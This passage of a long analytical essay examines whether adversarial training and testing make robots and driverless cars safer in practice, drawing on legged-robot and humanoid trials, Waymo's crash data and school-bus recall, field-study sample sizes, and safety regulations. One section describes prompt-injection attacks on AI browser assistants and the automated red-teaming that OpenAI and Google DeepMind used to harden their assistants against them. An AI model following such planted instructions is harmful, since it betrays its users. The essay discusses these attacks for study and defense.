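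But Shi and colleagues don't report how much training the new adversaries received, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some weaknesses. Each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. In a separate simulated experiment, they trained a controller without sideways pushes, and an adversary learned to topple it toward one side. After a repair, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it toward the other side. The controller resisted pushes toward either side only after a second repair.

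The researchers also tested the repaired controller on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress. The robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the repaired one. This is the study's most encouraging result, because the repair helped on physical surfaces and not only against another attack by the same kind of program. Outdoors, the repaired robot crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads. Those trials show that the repair did not ruin the controller, but they can't show an improvement, because the researchers report no matching runs with the original, which its developers had designed for difficult ground.

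The robot became safer while still following its speed commands about as closely as before. On four kinds of terrain, the average difference between the commanded and actual speed changed by no more than 0.008 meters per second. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the adversary, because Shi and colleagues do not report a controller that received the same amount of extra training with random disturbances alone.

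### Counting falls

The ANYmal trials include no count of falls per hour in ordinary use with and without the repair, which would measure real-world reliability. Researchers rarely collect this figure because it requires so many hours of walking. Suppose the original controller falls once every ten hours and the repair halves that rate. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 68 falls across the two controllers, so each would need to walk for about 450 hours.

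Shorter trials are enough when falls are common. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports 79 runs on a trail over four days, measuring how far the robot rode before falling. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which can include runs that ended without a fall. Medical researchers often use this method to analyze survival times. The bicycle had no learned adversary, but the same measure would work for comparing two controllers.

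The bicycle trials also show that random variation during training is a strong alternative to an adversary. In simulation, a controller trained without random variation survived 95% of runs, about the same as controllers trained with it. On the physical bicycle, controllers trained without random variation caused such strong vibration that the bicycle fell immediately. An adversarially trained robot therefore has to outperform one trained with random disturbances, because outperforming one trained with no disturbances is too easy.

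### Humanoids on stairs and slopes

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared two controllers on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One was trained with random disturbances, and the other against an adversary that could use the same kinds of disturbance at the same maximum strength, so the main difference was how the disturbances were chosen.

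The adversary was penalized for every time step in which it interfered, so it learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and interfere at vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. In simulation, training against an adversary that interfered constantly had made the controller too cautious. At higher adversary strengths, the controller performed worse than one trained with random disturbances when nothing was disturbing the robot.

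On the physical robot, each controller made 20 attempts on each of five surfaces.

| Surface | Successes with random disturbances | Successes with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 64 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The differences on stairs and slopes are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain the gap on each of the other surfaces, but it is very unlikely to explain the overall difference. In simulation with random disturbances, the two kinds of controller had succeeded 94.4% and 97.4% of the time, so an engineer relying on that test would have had little reason to prefer either.

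This is the best direct evidence that training with an adversary can make a physical robot fall less often on terrain not selected by an attack. However, the comparison appears to use only one trained controller of each kind. Training runs of the same method can produce controllers of different quality, and testing each controller 100 times can't rule out that one came from a lucky run.

The course may also have affected the result. The controller trained with random disturbances often tripped at the joins between surfaces, where thin ridges were missing from the map the robot makes with its laser scanner. The other controller had trained against an adversary that distorted this map, which probably helped it cope. The advantage might be smaller in a building with few such ridges.

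Zhang and colleagues also had the robot imitate a 48-second dance. The version trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished. They don't report how many attempts they made, so this is only a demonstration.

For TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimeters tall, the adversary mattered less than the accuracy of the simulator. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three controllers trained with the same random disturbances. The first learned in a simulator with a simplified model of the legs and could not complete a 100-meter indoor course. The second learned with an accurate model and finished in about 6 minutes. The third also trained against an adversary similar to the one used on ANYmal and finished in 3.1 minutes.

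The accurate model determined whether TopA could finish, and the adversary was associated only with finishing faster. Simulated tests followed the same pattern. Under a steady push, the average time before a fall, out of a possible 10 seconds, rose from 4.8 seconds to 8.5 with the accurate model, and to 9.7 when the adversary was added.

The third controller also ran for 40 minutes of public demonstrations without intervention. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.5 interventions an hour. Maslennikov and colleagues give no comparable figure for the controller trained without an adversary.

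### A second arm that snatches

An earlier experiment used a physical adversary. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a two-armed Baxter robot to pick up objects, then trained an adversary to dislodge them. The adversary first chose among 15 ways of shaking the arm that held the object. Later it used the second arm to grab the object and pull, choosing among 36 grips.

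A robot that learns to grasp by trial and error normally counts any lift as a success, even if the object is about to slip. Here, a successful grasp earned a score of

1 − α × (the adversary's best estimated chance of dislodging the object)

where α sets how much the adversary matters. The robot therefore learned to prefer grasps that would survive an attack. The training took place on the real robot, so there was no simulation-to-reality gap to cross.

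The final test was an ordinary task with no adversary. The robot had to lift ten unfamiliar objects, with ten attempts at each.

| Training | Full grip force | Weak grip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasping only | 68% | 47% |
| With shaking | 80% | 58% |
| With shaking, then snatching | 82% | 65% |

The robot without an adversary had trained on more grasps in total, so extra data does not explain why the others did better. At full force, nearly all the improvement came from shaking. Snatching added only two successes in 100 attempts, both with the same toy turtle.

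The 100 attempts involved only ten objects, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would. After both kinds of adversarial training, five objects became easier to pick up, four stayed the same, and a hand tool became harder, with successes falling from ten out of ten to six. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the six objects that changed would occur about one time in five. Pinto and colleagues also compared their method with additional ordinary practice, but not with random shaking. The results therefore suggest that testing each grasp helps the robot learn, but not that a learned adversary tests grasps better than random shaking would.

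An experiment with a robot arm has a similar limitation. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly moved the target object while the arm was reaching for it. The arm succeeded 60% of the time if its training had included simulated adversarial movements, and 25% otherwise. The researchers credit the unpredictable changes that the adversary added to the training data, but training with random movements might have provided some of the same benefit.

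### Drones and small cars

Evidence from flying robots is more limited. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race against opponents that were also learning. These drones transferred to the real world more reliably than drones trained alone with the same simulator, random variation and hardware. But the opponents were trained to win the race, and making the other drone crash was at most a means to that, so the training was closer to self-play than to training against an adversary.

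The closest study on real hardware for small racing cars appears to be *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), which examines the effect of random variation on a research car but uses no learned adversary.

The most careful comparison for drones was done only in simulation. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (Nguyen et al., 2026) trained pairs of a drone and a robot arm to work together on landings at sea. Some pairs trained in random wind and others against an adversary that controlled the wind. The simulator adjusted the turbulence to keep the adversary's success rate near 30%, so that the adversary couldn't win through strong turbulence alone.

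Nguyen and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested every result in 10,000 landings per condition. This addresses the main weakness of the humanoid trials, since one lucky training run has little effect on the median. In the conditions used for training, the two versions were within about two percentage points of each other. In rougher seas than either had trained for, the adversary's advantage grew:

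| Sea state | Landings with random-wind training | Landings with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 60.0% |

The test wind came from the same random generator used to train the first version, so it did not favor the adversarially trained one. That version was more cautious and took two or three seconds longer to land, which Nguyen and colleagues consider a minor drawback. They expect its advantage to carry over to physical drones, which will meet conditions that the simulator doesn't reproduce, but they have not yet tested this with a real landing.

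## Safety records of deployed systems

In the humanoid trials, researchers could test two controllers on the same staircase, but a company with a driverless fleet usually wants every car on its latest software. Outsiders can therefore compare the fleet's safety record only with that of human drivers or with the fleet's own past record. Waymo publishes detailed safety data for such comparisons. Its cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and public documents describe the software update that introduced this failure, the repair, and the violations that followed.

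### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. The approximate counts below follow from Waymo's published totals and percentages.

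| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes runs from 79% to 85%. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wider, from 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. Chance alone therefore can't explain either reduction.

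The results for single cities are sometimes much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

The benchmark also involves some judgment, because Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, partly addresses this problem. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90%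 fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which breaks down the rates by crash type. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to Hawkins, who covers transportation for The Verge. Waymo itself describes at least two omissions. It leaves out freeway miles because it has too few, and it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

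The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected from the human benchmark (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. The published totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. Software fixes can do less to prevent the second kind.

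### A steady gap

Waymo's lead over human drivers hasn't grown much by the broadest measure, though it might be expected to if repairs were steadily making the fleet safer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.14 million miles, which ended in October 2023. The reduction was 82% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, in its *From the road* (2026) at 220 million, and in the latest figures.

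The reduction in serious crashes grew from 92% to 95% between the 170-million-mile update and the latest one. But one more serious crash would lower the latest figure by almost two percentage points, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement.

The repairs may have helped even though the gap between Waymo and human drivers stayed steady. Waymo expanded into new areas during this period, and its crash rate might have risen more without the repairs. The human benchmark also changed, from 2.80 injury crashes per million miles in the first comparison to 3.77 in the latest. Waymo's rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67, but the first figure is based on only about three crashes.

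We also can't tell from the low crash rate which part of Waymo's development produced it. Waymo's cars have many sensors, obey speed limits, can't be impaired by alcohol and can request help from a remote worker. A fleet with these advantages could have far fewer crashes than human drivers even if it had never been tested with a learned adversary. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because separating them would make each comparison less precise, so the totals can't show whether one release was safer than the one before.

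### Testing before release

Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against a set of acceptance criteria before using it without a driver. Some of this evaluation is done in simulation. In one study, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

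Like other tests based on crash records, this one contained only situations in which people had failed. Waymo's safety page doesn't mention learned adversaries. The company may use them, but its published safety record can't be credited to them.

To decide whether a simulated crash reveals a weakness, testers need to know what a good driver would have done. Waymo has long used a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. In June 2026, it introduced an improved version called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology and published in *Nature Communications* (Waymo, 2026). ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people continually predict what will happen next and act to bring about the outcomes they want. It is meant to represent a careful, competent human, and Waymo uses it to judge how well its software avoids crashes.

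ReD needs no hand-written rules or human labeling, so Waymo says it could assess thousands of scenarios. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* describes the aim as testing the virtual driver against Waymo's robotaxis.

Engineers could use a model like this to decide which crashes are worth fixing, which was a problem for the searches in simulation. If an adversary causes a crash that ReD would have avoided, the software probably has a weakness worth repairing. If ReD crashes too, engineers can give the case less attention. This resembles the regret method, with the reference driver in place of the second learner. It would be less useful where a car breaks a rule without coming close to a collision, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

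### An update that caused a failure

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. Afterward, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. The feature had not caused this behavior before it received the new predictions.

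NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 after a news report from Atlanta, where a Waymo car had come out of a side street and driven around a stopped bus near children getting off. NHTSA pointed out that other cases were likely because the fleet was by then driving about two million miles a week. Waymo dates the first known case to September 22.

Waymo's engineers noticed the rising number of violations in October and traced the cause. The company sent a software fix to all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

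An adversary trained in the usual way, with rewards only for collisions, would probably have missed this fault, which Waymo says caused none. To find it, engineers would have had to include the traffic law in the safety requirement and use a simulator in which school buses had working lights and stop arms.

### Violations after the repair

The recall report states only that Waymo deployed the repair after "successful validation", without giving the number of test scenarios, the pass mark or the results. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent in December, asked Waymo for all its relevant tests and simulations. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

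The violations continued after the repair. Waymo told the Austin school district on November 5 that its update was in place, but a November 20 district memo reported five violations after that, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five may have involved unrepaired cars, because some did not receive the update until November 17. A clearer case came on December 1, when a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*.

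In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for four hours of testing with two cars. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on different light patterns and conditions. The district recorded two or three more violations afterward. Even a perfect result in the parking lot would have proved little, because testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one bus in 1,000.

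The most revealing violation, on January 12, 2026, is described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

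This was the same violation with a different cause. The November repair stopped the software from prioritizing the flow of traffic over the bus, but it couldn't prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. In Frankl and colleagues' terms, engineers had removed one failure region and left another. Testing the driving software alone would not have found the second region, because the failure also involved the remote worker and the question on that worker's screen.

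### Whether the failure rate fell

The counts from Austin allow a rough comparison of two periods. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, 2025. By mid-January, the district had recorded a total of 24. The table assumes that holidays took up three weeks of the second period.

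| Period | Violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14 | 19 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| November 15 to January 14 | 5 | 5.7 | 0.9 |

The weekly rate fell by about 42%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 83% to a rise of 61%. The rate is not adjusted for changes in the number of Waymo cars or the miles they drove. The sources also differ slightly on the total, which Education Week (2026) gives as 23.

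The two periods don't neatly separate faulty from repaired software either. The faulty release did not reach most cars until mid-September, four weeks into the first period. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or were not among those citations.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, but if it reaches that conclusion, it can seek a new or wider recall.

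That majority is compatible with a large improvement, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair. If NHTSA counted incidents over six later months of school and found equal numbers before and after, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. If nearly all the incidents came afterward, the rate could have risen. The totals would show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has kept them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

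Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. If it is complete, it is the best evidence of improvement. Schools were open for about 23 weeks between March and early November, so even the lower Austin rate would have produced about 20 violations in that city alone. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket. Waymo had also collected more data and made further changes by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to the November repair alone.

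It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. Drivers in Austin illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of the total. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

A police officer for the school district told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet learns differently from a person because Waymo can put a successful repair in every car within two weeks, though it can spread a new fault just as widely.

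### Taking cars off the road while engineers work

Before engineers can fix a fault, they can reduce the danger by keeping cars away from the situations that trigger it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo would do so. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

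Waymo was more cautious after problems in freeway construction zones in 2026. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving, began installing a repair on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25. Nine days is a very short time to learn whether a rare failure has been fixed. On November 30, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported a recall of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. A second recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

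The two freeway recalls may have different causes. But together with the school bus case, they show that a repair alone is little evidence of better reliability on the road. In each case the repair reached the cars quickly, but it was harder to establish that the whole class of failures had become rarer.

### Software agents with real attackers

Some developers of AI assistants have described the role of a learned adversary in a released product more openly than car makers have. They are concerned about *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a web page or email makes the assistant follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

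In December 2025, OpenAI described how it was hardening ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an assistant that can click and type for the user, against attacks. The company had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that attacks the assistant. The attacking model proposes text, and a simulator runs the assistant against it and returns a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises the text and tries again. When this process uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the assistant to resist them, strengthened the safeguards around it, and sent the update to users.

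A learned adversary's discovery thus led directly to a change in a released product, which nobody has documented publicly for ACAS X. However, OpenAI did not publish the attacks' success rate before and after the update, and it declined to tell the news site TechCrunch whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. It also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

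In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind described attacking its Gemini models with automated methods that adapted to each defense. Some defenses that worked well against a fixed set of attacks were much less effective against adaptive ones, much as KataGo beat the original adversary and then lost to a retrained one. Training Gemini on successful attacks made it better at ignoring planted instructions and had little effect on its ordinary work, but some attacks still succeeded.

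These results are a closer measure of real-world reliability than a car's collision rate under attack, because people deliberately try to make web assistants fail. An adversary that searches for the easiest attack therefore imitates part of what the assistants encounter in use. But the companies measured success only in their own tests. Counting successful attacks in actual use would be difficult, since a user whose assistant has leaked an email may never find out.

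### A field study that could isolate the effect

To learn whether adversarial testing makes a fleet safer, a company would have to operate two versions of its software that differ only in whether it used adversarial testing to improve them. Nobody appears to have published such a study for driverless cars.

1. Two teams start from the same software. One repairs failures found by a learned adversary, while the other spends the same computing and engineering time on failures from random simulation. If the second team did nothing, the study would measure the value of extra work in general.
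2. Each morning, the company assigns cars at random to one version or the other. Both groups serve the same neighborhoods at the same hours, and the dispatch system ignores the version when it chooses a car for a trip.
3. The company introduces the adversary's version at different times in different cities, in a random order. A change in weather or the start of the school year then can't easily pass for an effect of the software.
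4. The researchers choose the outcomes in advance, and the people who classify crashes don't know which version was driving.

The main obstacle is the number of miles. Let r₁ and r₂ be the crash rates of the two versions per million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs approximately this many million miles:

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

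If the first version has one crash per million miles and the second has 20% fewer, the rates are 1 and 0.8. The formula gives 7.85 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 353 million miles per group. Detecting a 50% reduction would take about 47 million miles per group. The table applies the same formula to Waymo's current crash rates.

| Outcome | Current rate per million miles | Reduction to detect | Miles per group |
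|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 50% | 70 million |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 20% | 527 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 50% | 4.3 billion |

Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, and with the whole fleet taking part, it could detect a 50% reduction in injury crashes in less than nine months. Detecting a 20% reduction would take more than five years, and detecting a 50% reduction in serious crashes would take more than 40 years.

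Halving Waymo's injury crashes through adversarial testing would be difficult. Suppose that other drivers cause half of these crashes in ways that no software could prevent. Testing would have to eliminate all the remaining crashes to halve the total. Eliminating half of them would reduce the total by 25%.

A single repair usually changes the overall crash rate too little for a field study to detect in practice. If vehicles crash once per million miles and a fault causes 1% of those crashes, the groups with and without the repair would each have to drive about 156 billion miles to show that it worked. A field study therefore has to evaluate adversarial testing as a whole, with many repairs combined, or measure the specific failure that engineers repaired.

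The second option is much more practical. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, detecting a halving of that rate would require about 47,000 encounters with stopped buses in each group. Waymo installed its school bus repair over 12 days, during which repaired and unrepaired cars were on the road together. This was a small natural experiment, though Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced only two or three in that time. NHTSA asked Waymo which software version each car was using at the time of an incident, so it may be able to compare repaired and unrepaired cars.

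Even with enough miles, one lucky training run could explain the result, as in the humanoid trials, because every car in a group runs the same software. To rule that out, the company would have to repeat the study with several pairs of versions.

A company would also find it hard to justify leaving a known danger in half its fleet. If the adversary found that cars failed to stop for pedestrians, the company would have to repair every car immediately. A study could still compare versions that each team believes are ready for release, with any urgent repair added to both. Sharing these repairs would understate the adversary's value, because its most important discoveries would also help the comparison group.

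### ACAS X in service

Safety improvements are just as hard to show statistically for aircraft. No published study appears to compare how often aircraft using ACAS X and aircraft using TCAS have near mid-air collisions, so the evidence that ACAS X is safer still comes from simulation.

By the same formula, it would take almost a million such encounters with each system to confirm the difference found in the largest simulated set. Airlines could learn much sooner whether ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts, because alerts are far more common than near collisions. That would test one of the reasons for replacing TCAS, but it wouldn't show whether the stress tests prevented any collisions.

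### Near misses as a faster measure

Researchers can shorten a study by counting near misses, such as emergency braking or passing within a fixed distance of a pedestrian. If there are 20 near misses for every crash, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 18 million miles per group for near misses, compared with 353 million for crashes. Waymo's whole fleet, divided into two groups, would drive the 18 million miles per group in about two months.

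Measuring safety by near misses instead of crashes saves time only if the two fall together, and a repair can easily change the relationship between them. Suppose a car has 20 near misses and one crash per million miles. Engineers teach it to keep a greater distance from other cars, which eliminates eight of the near misses, a 40% drop. The crash rate doesn't change, because the crash happens when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and the repair doesn't fix that fault.

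The number of near misses can also rise because a car has become safer. If the car learns to brake hard in situations where it used to crash, some of its crashes become near misses.

Near misses are a less reliable measure of a repair's safety benefit if engineers also used them to guide the adversary's search. Adaptive stress testing rewards the adversary for small miss distances, so repairs based on its results may be especially good at increasing the distance between vehicles. A field study that judged those repairs by distance would favor them even if they didn't prevent crashes.

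Before relying on a near-miss measure, researchers could use past data to calculate it for earlier software releases or different parts of a city, then check whether those with more near misses also had more crashes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes might be enough to show that a measure is very poor, but dividing them among many releases would leave only a few in each.

Minor collisions offer a compromise measure of safety. In 41% of the reported crashes between vehicles or involving a Waymo alone, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo says nobody can reliably estimate how often human drivers have such crashes, so they can't be used to compare its cars with human drivers. They can be used to compare two versions of the software, because the same sensors record minor collisions for both. They are actual collisions, but a car that scrapes fewer parked vehicles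 may be no better at avoiding a child who runs into the road.

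## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

When regulators have to decide whether a driverless car may carry passengers, the car has driven far too few miles to measure its crash rate. Many regulators now ask for a safety case that backs each specific claim about the car with evidence.

A failure that a learned adversary finds counts against a safety claim until engineers fix it or show that it is rare enough to accept. A search that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate, so it supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough and the simulator accurate.

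### A claim about pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in a small town. One claim in its safety case is that a shuttle won't hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking speed.

The company trains an adversary that controls a simulated pedestrian. In 20,000 runs, the adversary causes the shuttle to hit the pedestrian by stopping halfway across and then walking on. Engineers retrain the driving program, and the same adversary causes no collisions in another 20,000 runs.

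An independent assessor objects that this adversary learned its attack against the old program and may not have learned any other. The simulator also gives the shuttle the pedestrian's exact position, so tests in it can't reveal detection failures.

To answer the first objection, the engineers train five new adversaries from scratch. All five defeat the old program within 2,000 runs, and none defeats the new one in 20,000. This shows that the searches could find a fault of this kind, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

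To answer the second question, they run the real shuttle 300 times on a track without hitting a dummy that hesitates at random moments. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that the collision rate for such crossings is below 1%. Recordings from the town show a pedestrian hesitating like this on one trip in 1,000. If that figure is right, the shuttle will have fewer than one such collision per 100,000 trips.

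At 200 trips a day, that limit still allows a collision about every 16 months. The assessor might reasonably require the shuttle to slow down near pedestrians until the company has better evidence.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with accidents in which nothing has broken. The crosswalk car that ignored people beyond the curb is an example, because its software worked as programmed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new ones once the vehicle is in use.

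A learned adversary is well suited to searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, and engineers can then fix the new failures it finds. But it does not reveal dangers outside its control, such as a flooded road.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases first published in 2020. It lists subjects that a safety case must address, including the validity of any simulation the developer relies on, but sets no performance threshold for the vehicle. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would show if a claim were no longer true. A developer could offer an adversarial search as evidence under either standard, but neither requires a learned adversary.

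### The European Union's rules

ISO 21448 has some legal weight in Europe because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires assessors of driverless vehicles to be competent in an earlier version of the standard. The regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or in a parking facility. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and the details below come from the 2022 text.

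The regulation lists situations that a vehicle must handle if they can arise where it operates. Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios to cover other reasonably foreseeable dangers, and document how they did it. They can start from expert knowledge or recorded data, but shouldn't limit themselves to values already observed. A learned adversary would qualify as a way to generate these scenarios, although the regulation doesn't mention one.

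For one common type of crash, the regulation also settles which failures count. If another vehicle cuts in, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v is the closing speed in meters per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 meters per second squared. The other quarter of a second allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometers per hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 meters. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. (The threshold is longer for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers.) Engineers could build this rule into an adversary's reward so that it earned nothing for unavoidable crashes.

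The rule for pedestrians is that a vehicle traveling at up to 60 kilometers per hour must not hit an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 kilometers per hour, whatever maneuver the vehicle is making. The dummy at GoMentum Station moved at 3.6 kilometers per hour, so the car would have broken this rule in the run where it hit the dummy. The minimum set of track tests does not include a pedestrian who stops partway and then walks on, so an assessor who ran only those tests could have missed the fault.

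### When a failure is rare enough

The regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers can justify a different measure. Under the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show by driving alone that its vehicles meet this limit. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo has driven.

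Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human driver in every safety-relevant scenario, as well as overall. Suppose an adversary finds that a shuttle handles wheelchair users worse than human drivers do. The shuttle may still be safer on average because it meets so few wheelchair users, but the manufacturer can't use that average to excuse the failure.

### What makes a simulator credible

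The European Commission allows simulation as supporting evidence, especially for situations that are difficult to stage, but not as a replacement for the required physical tests. A manufacturer that uses it has to submit a "simulation handbook" and show that the simulator is capable, accurate, correct, usable and fit for its purpose. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

- check the code, and explore the inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic
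- estimate the numerical errors
- identify the parameters that affect the results most
- compare the simulator with physical measurements, such as detection rates, vehicle paths and the moment when braking begins
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add suitable safety margins

The simulator must also be able to replay a random run exactly, which helps engineers tell a real failure from a flaky one.

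The regulation sets no minimum level of agreement between simulation and reality. The manufacturer chooses and justifies a tolerance, which the authority may check with its own physical tests. This is sensible because simulators vary so much, but an authority could easily accept a tolerance that is too loose, because few published studies report figures to compare it with.

Simulator validation is especially difficult for adversarial tests. A manufacturer validates the simulator on chosen scenarios and then has to argue that it performs equally well in others. An adversary that exploits simulator errors may produce the scenarios where the simulator is least accurate. Engineers could first use an adversary to look for unrealistic behavior in the simulator, then use one to test the car.

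### Monitoring after approval

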